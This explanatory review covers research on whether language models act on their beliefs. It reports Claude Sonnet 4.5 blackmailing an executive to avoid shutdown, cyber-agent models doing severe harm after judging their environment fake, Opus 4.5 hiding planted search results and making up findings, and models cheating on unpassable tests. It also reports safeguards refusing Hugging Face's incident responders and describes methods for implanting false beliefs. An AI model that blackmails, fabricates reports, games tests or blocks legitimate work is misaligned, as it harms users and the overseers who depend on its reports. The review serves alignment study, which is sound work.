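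Researchers used a tool that describes a model's activations in words to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not stated. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

#### The research model

The research model used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It too read the evidence selectively, counting 31 per cent of what it found as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy shown each item separately counted 66 per cent.

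The model did eventually stop, but this was partly luck. When researchers restarted it from the moment it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of reruns, and it never did when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one. The one favourable comparison in the July report therefore rested on an unusual run. The model always backed off when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, never when they began it with a statement that everything was simulated, and 14 per cent of the time when the opening was neutral. This suggests that the model acted on the belief that the target was real once it had put that belief into words, and that its main problem was reaching the belief.

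The model had also lost access to its intended target and had no way to end the task. In every rerun where researchers gave it a command to do so, it gave up within four turns of losing the target. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in a similar position tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault prevented it. It assumed the outside systems it reached were part of the exercise, though it never called its environment simulated.

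#### Newer models in a simulated version

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise with similar features and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to do serious harm when they reached it.

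In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when it no longer recognised the test, whereas the cybersecurity models did serious harm only when they thought the situation was fake. The tasks may explain the difference. Blackmail was not part of Sonnet 4.5's task, and it saw the scenario as a test of its ethics. The cybersecurity models were told to attack something, so believing that nothing was real removed their main reason to hold back. In the simulated exercise that belief was correct, so it is hard to tell how often the newer models would attack a real target.

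## What does a model do when it takes another party to be hostile?

A model that takes another party to be hostile may believe that the party is lying, that it wants to harm someone, or that it threatens the model's task or continued operation. These beliefs justify different responses, and one may be true without the others. Testers, for example, often deceive a model but, unlike attackers and scammers, rarely mean anyone harm.

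| What the model believes | What the belief justifies |
|---|---|
| The party is lying | Giving its statements less weight |
| The party wants to harm someone | Refusing help that would contribute to the harm |
| The party threatens the model's task or continuation | Protecting what is at risk by legitimate means, such as saving the work or telling the operator |

A model may believe that another party means harm, is lying, or threatens its continuation, and often only one of these is true. Someone who openly asks how to poison a neighbour means harm but isn't lying, so the model should believe the statement and refuse. A customer who exaggerates a fault to get a refund is lying but may deserve help with everything else. An executive who plans to replace a model threatens its continuation but may be honest and well-meaning.

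Giving a statement less weight is different from believing the opposite. Under Bayes' rule, the effect of a statement, like that of an opponent's move, depends on how much more likely the party is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose the model starts at even odds. If the party would make the statement 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 10 per cent when it is false, the probability that it is true rises to 90 per cent. If the party is equally likely to make it either way, the probability stays at 50 per cent. The model has reason to believe the opposite only if the party makes the statement more often when it is false. Detecting a liar therefore usually leaves the model with one less source of information and doesn't tell it what is true.

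### Planted search results

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) describes a case in which a model seems to have detected a lie and then handled it badly. An auditing program invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model chose recent interpretability research. The auditor returned fake results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 left them out of its answer and reported progress in interpretability that it had made up.

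The Jacobian lens showed "fake", "injection", "false", "fraud" and "poison" at a position inside the search results. A *prompt injection* is text that someone plants in material a model will read, to manipulate its behavior. When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, the lens showed "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure" instead.

The model was right that the search results were fabricated, and it was reasonable to ignore their content, but this did not justify inventing other findings. However sure it was, the model should also have reported the results with a warning. If they were genuine, the user needed to hear about them, and if someone had planted them, the user needed to know that the search tool was returning false information. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 discusses deception by omission in its alignment tests, though in this case the model also made a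 false report.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the injection led the model to omit the results. That is plausible, but here they only read the activations, whereas in the blackmail scenario they also removed some. The results were embarrassing to the model's developer, which could be a separate reason for omitting them. Researchers could test this by planting equally suspicious results about another company. The lens also doesn't show whom the model blamed. A model that suspected the user of planting the results might see less need to warn them than one that suspected an outsider of attacking the user.

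### Opponents with a bad reputation or a bad record

Controlled experiments can show how much a model's behaviour depends on the other party by changing only what the model learns about that party. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Players earned 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 2. The researchers described the opponent as cooperative, competitive or unknown. A script then played either a generous strategy, which rewards cooperation and often forgives defection, or an extortionate one, which exploits its partner while cooperating just often enough to keep the partner interested in cooperating. After each round the model also saw a picture of the opponent's face, which could look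 pleased or regretful about the outcome.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each played 10 games in each of the 18 combinations.

| What varied | Friendly version | Hostile version |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's reputation | 61.9% cooperation | 41.5% |
| Opponent's strategy | 91.2% | 17.7% |

The opponent's conduct affected cooperation far more than its reputation did. The averages imply that models cooperated about 60 per cent of the time with opponents of unknown reputation, so a bad reputation lowered cooperation by roughly 18 points, while a good one raised it by only about 2.

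The models often explained their defections against extortionate opponents as tit-for-tat. They were right that the opponent was exploiting them, but defecting in response probably lowered their own scores. Suppose an extortionate strategy ensures that its gain above the 3 points for mutual defection is three times its partner's. Over a long game, a partner that always cooperates then averages about 3.9 points a round, compared with 3 for one that always defects. Retaliation would help if it led the opponent to adopt a less extortionate strategy, but these opponents followed fixed rules.

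A model may defect even when it doesn't think its opponent is hostile. In the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate, GPT-5.2 defected against every generous opponent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 defected against none of them.

Older models sometimes defected against a player described as hostile even when they had no reason to. De Melo and colleagues had Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o play a *harmony game*, in which cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. The models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. In one case GPT-4o explained that defecting was safer because its opponent had a competitive reputation and both had defected in the previous round. It associated hostility with defection without checking the payoffs. The three newer models cooperated in every round of this game.

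Models also retaliate when nobody describes the opponent to them. *M-CARE* (2026) reports 10 repeated trust games in which one model, Claude Haiku, was instructed to be aggressive and its opponent, Claude Sonnet, had no special instructions. Both cooperated in 46 rounds and both defected in 56. Sonnet never defected first. Without the aggressive instructions, both models cooperated in every round. Ten games is a small sample, but the result fits the larger study.

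How harshly a model retaliates is harder to measure, because its opponents' behaviour can differ too. *Not a Monolith* (2026) had Chinese models write strategies for aggressive, neutral and cooperative players. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cooperative strategies cooperated with aggressive ones 37 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-Max's almost never did. But DeepSeek's aggressive strategies also cooperated with cooperative players 28 per cent of the time, and Qwen's never did. Both models may therefore have written strategies that simply match their opponents' behaviour.

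### Distrust of people but not of machines

A bad record can make a model expect a loss or think that someone means to exploit it. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) separated these two effects by changing who controlled the outcome. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about how people use AI assistants. One set said that users mostly want to help others, and another said that users mostly want to exploit others.

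Each trained model then received $10 and chose how much to send to another player. The game tripled the amount sent, and the other player could return some of it. In some versions, a random device set the amount returned, and the other player kept the rest. The table shows the average amount sent after the model saw a record of ten earlier exchanges.

| Who decides the return | Record | Model trained on helpful users | Model trained on exploitative users |
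|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Generous | about $8.6 | $7.3 |
| User of an AI assistant | Generous | about $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The model trained on exploitative users sent almost nothing to a person who had returned little, but sent most of its money to a device that had returned just as little. If past returns predict the next one, the model was likely to lose money in both cases, but it limited its losses well only when they could come from a person's bad intentions. After the same training, a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, showed a smaller difference in the same direction, sending $1.5 to the person and $3.5 to the device.

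When the other party was an AI assistant's user with a record of generosity, the two Qwen models expected almost the same return on $10, about $15, but one sent $8.6 and the other, distrustful model sent $3.7. If returns are proportional to the amount sent, the distrustful model gave up about $3.15 by its own forecast. This is a belief-action gap if the model's only goal is to maximize its own money. But the user would keep half of the tripled sum, and a model with a negative view of users might also aim to limit their gains.

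Believing that users were hostile didn't reliably make a model refuse requests. Kumar and colleagues gave the models harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of each request. The distrustful model attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of the harmless requests, while no other model did so for more than 2 per cent. It still helped with most of them, scoring 0.79 for assistance compared with 0.87 for the original Qwen. On malicious requests it was more helpful than the original, scoring 0.27 compared with 0.03.

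A model that refused whenever it suspected harm would have shown the opposite pattern. Training may have taught the model studied here that assistants normally handle exploitative requests, since the documents describe people using AI tools for such purposes. Its suspicion would then change its opinion of the user without giving it a reason to refuse.

The distrustful model's suspicion also responded little to evidence about the individual requester. For models trained on the other sets of documents, showing five earlier requests with an exploitative rather than a helpful purpose raised the share of ambiguous requests they judged unfavourably by 26 to 29 percentage points. For the distrustful model the share did not change, partly because it already judged 99 per cent of ambiguous requests unfavourably when it saw no history, which left little room for an increase.

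### When the defenders look like attackers

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and mistaken suspicion then hindered the company's investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. According to the company, these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

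Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models. The company had been testing their hacking ability with reduced refusals and without the filters it uses in its products. The attacking models therefore had weaker restrictions than the commercial models the defenders tried to use. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face later identified those commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

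Probably no model believed that Hugging Face's staff were criminals. Many providers run separate *classifiers*, programs that scan requests and replies and block some of them regardless of what the main model would have done. A classifier can therefore treat a defender as hostile without the model having any belief about the defender. In April 2026, Helton asked Claude Code about new options in a common programming tool and received a standard error message about restricted cyber content, which seems to have come from a classifier (*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, 2026). Hugging Face's first report attributes the problem to "guardrails", and the later account describes models refusing, so classifiers and the models themselves may both have been involved.

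Attackers and defenders submit the same material, so the text of such a request can't show which of them sent it. If 30 per cent of those who submit a certain kind of malicious code are attackers, reading the code more carefully won't change that figure. Whether to help then depends on the stakes, as in the example of the file from an unknown sender, and refusing could be right even though most senders are defenders. If defenders were 20 times as likely as attackers to pass an identity check, only about 2 per cent of those who passed would be attackers.

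The developers' responses follow this reasoning. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders better access to its models. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* verifies the identity of security workers and loosens the safeguards for them. Its lowest tier covers incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for this tier within two days, which is slow for a company under attack, so defenders would need to apply beforehand. It also warns that some permitted work will still be refused or blocked.

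Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. The company's own report is milder. It recommends having a capable model ready to run in-house, and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

Making a model more suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because the model tends to become warier of honest parties as well as hostile ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, used as a coding agent, refuses malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. If Sonnet 5 had only become better at telling the two apart, it would refuse more malicious requests and fewer legitimate ones. It may be better at that too, but some of its improvement seems to come from refusing more readily.

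### A belief about someone, or a general state of alarm?

A model might represent hostility as a fact about a particular party, such as "this user wants to exploit me", or it might enter a general state, something like fear or anger, that changes how it treats everyone. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, provide evidence about such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which they could use both to read the model's activations and to steer its behavior. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

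These vectors mostly track the emotion that matters at the current point in the text. In conversations, the model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and a nearly unrelated set for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant, and the same directions worked for characters called Person 1 and Person 2. When a text mentioned an angry person and a calm one and later referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, so the model can retrieve the emotion linked to a particular person.

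Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal that would track a character's emotion throughout a conversation and did not find a convincing one. A probe trained to do this identified hidden emotions in its test dialogues 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. If the model does keep a lasting record of a character's emotion, the record may be information at earlier tokens that attention retrieves when needed.

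Emotion is also different from intention, since an angry customer may mean no harm and a cheerful scammer does. Two of the study's examples show vectors responding to danger or wrongdoing instead of to what the user felt. When a user happily reported taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, although nobody was hostile or frightened. When another user asked for ways to keep young, low-income gamblers spending, the "angry" vector was active while the model listed the harms, and less active once it refused. The vector might reflect a judgment of the user, or only the kind of reaction the model was preparing to write.

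The researchers steered an early version of Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario to see whether such states affect action. The released version recognised the test too often to be useful for this experiment.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The model had the same emails as evidence about the executive in every case, but steering may have changed what it concluded from them. In one unsteered run, the model wrote that the executive might be planning to wipe it but that it shouldn't jump to conclusions. In a run steered towards desperation, it wrote that it would be permanently destroyed within minutes. Steering may have made the threat seem more certain, made survival seem more important, or made the model choose more rashly. Asking the steered model for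 the probability of a shutdown would help to distinguish these explanations.

Desperation also made the model cheat more often when there was no other party to blame. The researchers gave it programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As they steered from strongly against "desperate" to strongly towards it, the share of attempts with cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain desperation's effect on it.

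The distrust that Kumar and colleagues trained into Qwen looks more like a belief about particular parties than a general state of alarm, which should have made the model wary of the random device as well as the person. Models trained on sad stories in which nobody was at fault hardly ever described users as manipulative. The researchers also steered the trusting and distrustful models along a direction for negative emotion, by up to four times the natural difference between them, and the amounts sent changed by at most $0.13. Stronger steering changed the amounts more, so emotion has some bearing on trust, but it explains little of the difference between these models.

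A general state such as anger can also act together with a belief about a party. Moderate steering towards "angry" raised the rate of blackmail, but under strong steering the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which gave away its leverage. The anger had disrupted its planning, but its message still attacked the executive who was going to shut it down.

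## Does training a belief into a model change how it acts?

Steering a model towards anger or desperation may change several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether a belief helped cause what the model did next. Researchers can also use training to test the link between belief and action. They can teach a model a fact without showing it the behaviour that the fact would justify, then check whether the behaviour appears.

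Suppose researchers train the agent from the grid world on articles that say every red door in certain buildings is locked but contain no grids or moves. If the agent then fetches a key before it approaches a red door, the natural explanation is that it acquired a belief and acted on it. Kumar and colleagues ran this kind of experiment. Their documents described exploitative users but not the game in which the models later sent less money. Hua and colleagues' experiment was different because they also trained their model to write type hints in tests.

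However, training might install a habit or a way of talking that only looks like a belief. For example, the agent might have learned to fetch a key whenever it sees a red door. Changing its goal would distinguish this habit from a belief that red doors are locked. If the agent had to find a door that would keep intruders out, it would go straight to a red one if it had the belief, but would go to fetch a key if it had only the habit. The main studies of trained-in beliefs don't reverse the goal like this, so their evidence for belief depends heavily on their other controls.

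### Documents written as if a false fact were true

*Synthetic-document fine-tuning* trains a model on texts that a language model has written as if some claim were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to give Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The method has three steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true, including background and consequences.
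2. Have a language model suggest kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents of each kind, write them and revise them.
3. Train the target model to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Each synthetic document also starts with a marker that the model doesn't have to predict. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

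Slocum and colleagues compared this method with the best of 20 persuasive system prompts and with a technique that edits specific weights. They measured *belief depth*, meaning how much an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge, by testing whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it in its activations the way it represents true statements.

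For the first part, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Document-trained and prompted models generally used the false facts in such tasks, except for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. Editing weights mostly failed to produce this behavior. A new association between "cake" and "450" could explain the oven code, but it is a poorer explanation of a changed maintenance budget, because the model has to reason that hotter ovens wear out sooner.

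Since prompted models also used the facts, this test doesn't show that a model believes them. The prompted models may only have accepted them for the task, as a lawyer accepts that a client is innocent. When the researchers told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted models gave the false answer much less often, but the document-trained models only slightly less often. Most document-trained models also kept to their claims through four turns of argument with Claude 4 Sonnet, often citing details from the invented world. Having a document-trained Qwen model reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference.

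Beliefs that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By the standards of coherence and use described earlier, this counts as a partial belief at best.

Probes gave mixed results. Ordinary truth probes usually classified the implanted claims as true, whether they came from documents or from a prompt, so they missed the difference that the challenges revealed. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and used probes to search for a direction in its activations that separated false claims from true ones. These probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's training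 data ended. But detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected an effect of that wording.

### One model for many false facts

Synthetic-document fine-tuning normally requires a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained one model, based on Qwen3-8B, on documents about up to 10,000 false facts. They put a tag containing the relevant fact before each document. They then put a new false fact in the tag and gave the model tasks that depended on it, such as debugging code whose correct fix would differ if the fact were true.

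A response counted as showing belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag as a source, even in the chain of thought. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. Some of this increase comes from the model citing its source less often. When the original model acted on a fact in the tag, it nearly always cited the tag, so the response didn't count. But citing a source isn't a sign of disbelief, since an engineer can cite a manual for a figure and also believe the figure.

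On estimates and questions about consequences, the new model did nearly as well as models trained on documents about a single fact, except for events after its training data ended. In practical tasks like debugging, it cited the tag much more often than those models, and it backed down more easily when a user pushed back.

To check whether the model was only pretending to believe the false fact, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared when the original model processed an answer based on a false fact. They also appeared when a document-trained model processed an answer based on a false fact it had not been trained on. They were much weaker in the new model, which counts against the idea that it internally represented the fact as false. But training also weakened these words for false statements outside the tag, so it may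 have made the model less sensitive to falsehood in general.

Training a model on documents about a single fact has a similar side effect. Models trained this way lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, while the new model kept most of it. A model that uses an implanted fact may therefore have both acquired a belief and become more credulous.

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on facts without citing the tag. Its scores rose, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. The reward could have taught the model to hide its source without changing what it believed.

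### Training on reactions to everyday events

A model can also learn a belief that its training data never states. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) based their prediction on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of how people think, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. On this theory, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", affects how a person reacts to, explains, copes with and remembers events.

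Wu and colleagues trained ten open-weight models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. GPT-4o wrote a reaction to each event for each of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. The researchers trained each version of a model on the reactions for only one belief.

They then gave the models a questionnaire with 96 situations, each followed by six replies, one for each belief. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice, rather than having the model write an answer. Five sections covered things that the training had not, such as why an event happened or what the person would do. In these sections, the share of replies matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 17 per cent. The table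 shows how the researchers tested simpler explanations.

| Simpler explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any fine-tuning has this effect | Train on neutral reactions to the same events | In three models, versions trained on a belief chose it more often in every comparison |
| The models repeat familiar wording | Look at the third of questions where the matching reply had the smallest advantage in similarity to the training text | The share still rose by 15 points |
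| The models only became gloomier or more cheerful | Count choices among the three beliefs with the same tone | The trained belief got 46 to 52 per cent, compared with 33 expected |
| Some sentences give the belief away | Train Llama 3.1 8B on the half from which the belief was harder to infer | The share rose by 17 points, compared with 22 for the easier half |

These controls rule out simple copying and a change of mood, but not a broader change in how the model talks. In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers measured how likely each reply was after the prompt "Say something" and subtracted this from its score. The shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the effect in that model therefore came from its being more likely to produce certain sentences whatever the question. Either a strong belief about itself or a habit of speech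 could cause this.

The models' judgements about other people also changed roughly as much as their judgements about themselves, even for a character who never appeared in training. The training seems to have changed something more general than the models' beliefs about themselves, because a belief that only the model is incapable would give it no reason to think the same of a stranger.

#### Saying "I don't know"

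Tests of behaviour on unrelated tasks are more informative. Wu and colleagues added the option "I don't know" to multiple-choice factual questions and compared versions trained to be incapable with versions trained to be capable. On questions that both versions answered correctly without the option, the incapable version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the capable version did. In Qwen3-8B, the probability was 20.3 per cent for the incapable version and 3.6 per cent for the capable one. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from training raising the probability in the incapable version and how much from training lowering it in the capable one.

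Copied wording can't easily explain the effect. The phrase "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 reactions written for the incapable belief and in 5 of the reactions written for the worthless belief, which had a smaller effect on this task.

If wrong answers have bad consequences, a model that expects to be wrong has a good reason to say "I don't know". In that case, its stated confidence should fall along with its willingness to answer. The table shows the difference between each negative belief and its opposite.

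| Model and belief | Stated confidence, from 1 to 9 | Probability of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, incapable | −2.3 | +6.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, worthless | −2.4 | +2.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, incapable | −1.5 | +15.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B, worthless | −1.4 | +0.8 points |

Both beliefs lowered stated confidence by about the same amount, but the incapable belief had a much larger effect on how often the models answered "I don't know", so stated confidence can't explain the difference. The incapable versions may have a belief about their ability that the confidence rating doesn't capture, or they may have learned a general reluctance to try.

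Wu and colleagues' theory also correctly predicted that models trained to believe they are worthless would be less likely to state a need of their own, by 7 to 15 points. Many of the other 15 measures changed with negative beliefs in general, and one changed in the opposite direction to the prediction. Stating the belief in a prompt reproduced the effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, so most of the effects don't depend on fine-tuning. But in Qwen3-8B, training raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 15.8 points, while no prompt raised it by more than 2.2, so training may have added a habit that the belief alone doesn't produce.

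### Reflections that the model never writes

Training a model on documents can change its activations on tasks that seem unrelated to them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained on documents about ways to cheat in coding tasks. Before any reinforcement learning, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began to answer ordinary coding requests. This is evidence of a change in the model's activations, but it doesn't show how that change affects the model's actions.

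Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect on actions with a method they call *counterfactual reflection training*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks and interrupted it at a random point in each. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and an answer of two to four paragraphs. Haiku had written the answers with help from principles in Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained Haiku to produce only the answers.

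During testing, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. In one test, it had to write a progress report as an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had created one itself. In the other, it had a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive, for example by overstating legal risks to win more business. Scores range from 0 for full honesty to 1 for open deception.

After training, the lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly". To test whether these representations affected behavior, the researchers removed the corresponding directions from both models.

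| Test | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Invented bug, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden instruction, directions removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions cut the difference between the models from 0.18 to 0.03 and didn't affect the original model. This is good evidence that the representations caused most of the improvement. In the second test, removing them made both models more deceptive and cut the difference only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of that improvement must have depended on something else.

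The first test is also fairly similar to the training. In some training examples, the model had just done something dishonest and learned to acknowledge it. Most of the improvement on the invented bug came from open admissions, so the model may simply have learned a habit of confessing when asked about its work. The hidden instructions are less like the training examples, so such a habit is less likely to explain the improvement there, but the evidence about what caused that improvement is weaker.

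Even where the representations caused the honesty, they may not be factual beliefs, since "I should tell the user" is closer to a goal. The experiment is evidence that a model can act on considerations it doesn't write down, but it is weaker evidence about whether factual beliefs guide action.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that demonstrating the desired behaviour was not the best way to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three invented scenarios, including the one about blackmail. This suggests that training does more than install habits, since demonstrations should work best if habits are mainly what it installs. Their first dataset contained about 10,000 examples of an AI model refusing to misbehave in similar situations. Other datasets added explicit ethical reasoning, or had the model advise a user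 who faced an ethical dilemma.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice contains no examples of an AI model resisting temptation, but it worked as well as 28 times as much data with such examples. It also gave better results on a broader set of alignment tests. But advice alone wasn't enough. The misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

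These results are hard to explain as imitation of an action, but they could reflect a habit of writing out ethical reasoning before acting. In one example, the trained model listed its options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and decided to comply with the shutdown. Preventing the model from writing its reasoning would show whether the improvement depends on that text. The training also taught the model what it ought to do, so it may have changed the model's goals more than its beliefs, as the reflections may have done.

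Kutasov and colleagues came closer to installing beliefs by training on synthetic documents about Claude's character and stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of document training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, but the models had trained on different numbers of documents, and training on more could have caused both.

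A model can learn a fact about Claude without applying it to itself. Believing that Claude is honest gives a model no reason to expect itself to be honest unless it also believes that it is Claude. After the document training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Before this training, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more in a research-sabotage scenario when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude.

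Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' successes are compatible with this, because they compared many datasets and kept the ones that worked. They also saw poor generalization from training directly on scenarios like those in the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, hardly ever attempted blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.
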